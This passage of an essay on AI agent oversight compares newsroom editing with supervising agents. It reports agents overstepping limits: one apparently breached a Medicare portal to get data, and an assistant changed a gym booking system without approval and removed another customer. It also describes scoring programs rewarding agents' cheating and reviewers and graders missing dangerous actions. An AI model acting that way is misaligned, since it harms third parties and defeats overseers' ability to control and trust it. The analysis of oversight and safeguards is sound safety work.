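A restriction set before the run could have prevented all seven. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation and now monitors all of that activity for misbehavior.

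This seems to contradict the newsroom cases, in which choosing good inputs prevented few errors. People choose both sources and permissions at the selection stage, but good sources only make errors less likely, while permissions can rule out a harmful action altogether. For example, an agent with no means of paying can't make a payment, however badly it reasons.

Limits on what an agent can do also rule out useful actions. OpenAI can run many tests offline, but a customer who wants an agent to book a flight has to let it use the internet and spend money. For customers, stopping the agent during the run matters more. In the hospital and cryptocurrency cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical or permitted, and a program could have paused the run at that point. In the hospital case, an AI grader was already checking the results, but it didn't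 consistently flag the behavior.

These seven cases all come from one company and, like the list of newsroom failures, include only what somebody discovered and disclosed. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a broader catalogue by the evaluation organisation METR, relies mostly on developers' public reports, so it may also lack much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

### Where the newsroom comparison fails

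The Medicare case shows the most important difference between an editor's job and an agent overseer's. OpenAI asked for research on medical spending, and the harm lay in how the agent obtained the data. Someone who read only the finished research might have found it accurate and well sourced. A newspaper faces the same problem if a reporter breaks into an office to get a genuine document, but reporters rarely do that, and an editor can ask where the document came from. An agent makes many choices during a task, and any of them can do harm that doesn't show in the final text.

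Checking only the result can even make the problem worse. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that OpenAI's scoring programs probably rewarded successful cheating during training. If a scoring program misses the cheating and rewards the result, the model becomes more likely to cheat again.

Reversibility differs too. An agent's actions range from perfectly reversible to permanent, while most published errors fall somewhere in between. Many agent actions are easier to undo than a published error. For example, a programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file exactly, and nobody will have been misled by today's. But a sent payment may be gone for good, and nobody can make a stranger forget a leaked medical record. Newspapers can correct a false story, but they corrected only about 2% of their flawed stories, and some readers went on believing a story after it was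 retracted.

Whether anyone can reverse an action also depends on who knows about it. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that got its user into gym classes by changing the booking system without approval. It removed another customer from a waiting list and was unable to put that person back. Gym staff might have been able to, but only if someone noticed. A person named in a false news story can read it, but a customer removed from a waiting list may assume the class was full.

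Volume is the other large difference. VG's 200 articles a day are a lot for one editor, but a team could read them all. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and one person reading a billion of them at a minute each would need more than 8,000 working years. People can read only a tiny sample, so they would almost certainly miss a break-in that happened only once.

Simple counts can catch some problems that reading can't. DSEwiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so a program that counted posts per website could have raised an alarm long before the total reached 17,000. Counting posts would not have caught the Medicare breach, which took only one run.

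The comparison between newsrooms and AI agents partly holds. Outsiders discovered the posts on the wiki, just as they discovered most of the errors that got past human editors. The testers who approved dangerous commands, like the editors who approved false quotations, were reviewing something that looked like ordinary work.

### Two sets of recommendations

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, sets out research priorities agreed by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents. Several, including auditability, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight, concern what people can see and do while an agent works. Another is least privilege, or giving an agent only the access its task requires.

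OpenAI's incidents support least privilege quite directly. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Keeping a test offline is an established method. They acknowledge that the evidence behind the ten principles is uneven, particularly for systems in which many agents interact. They also warn that behavior that undermines human control has become a major practical problem for safety testing, and that people may struggle to verify oversight when developers use one AI system to supervise another.

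Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, start from the question of who is able to act. They describe three settings:

- One organisation controls every agent.
- Several organisations share a set of rules.
- Agents meet on the open internet, where nobody is in charge.

An organisation can stop its own agents in the first setting, but in the others it increasingly depends on other people. The framework covers agents that deal with other agents, but the Medicare breach fits the last setting well. Services Australia could not switch off OpenAI's agent, and OpenAI could not repair the portal. The framework is an analysis of possible failures rather than a test of remedies, so the case for particular controls rests mainly on expert judgement.

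Reid and colleagues also warn of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". Anthropic's experiment provides some evidence for limiting how many prompts each reviewer handles. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts caught less than a third as many dangerous commands as those early in a session. But they still caught some, so the case for a limit is strongest when a program can take over the routine approvals. Anthropic didn't test whether people who see fewer prompts review each one better over weeks of work.

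The case for having people review the riskiest and least reversible actions relies on more judgement. The earlier arithmetic supports it if someone can identify those actions in advance, and auto mode's results suggest that a program can recognise many of the dangerous ones. But those results don't show that people will make good decisions about the actions the program passes to them. In Yan's experiment, people approved nearly half of the unrequested actions that an AI model had flagged.

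Another option is to delay the permanent part of an action. An agent can save a letter as a draft, move a file to a recycling folder instead of deleting it, or schedule a payment for the next day. These are sensible precautions, but there is little evidence that agents recover safely from mistakes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* finds that researchers have documented agents' growing ability to act more thoroughly than their ability to recover, and have sometimes tested recovery only in environments they could reset. A delay also helps only if someone checks the work before the delay ends. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare breach, so holding the agent's work for a day would have changed nothing. A delay also cannot undo an agent's reading of a confidential file.

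Better evidence supports planted failures, at least as a way to measure reviewers. Anthropic's experiment estimated the testers' detection rate to within about two percentage points without running anything dangerous, because it changed only the words on the screen. An organisation could do the same with its own approval prompts.
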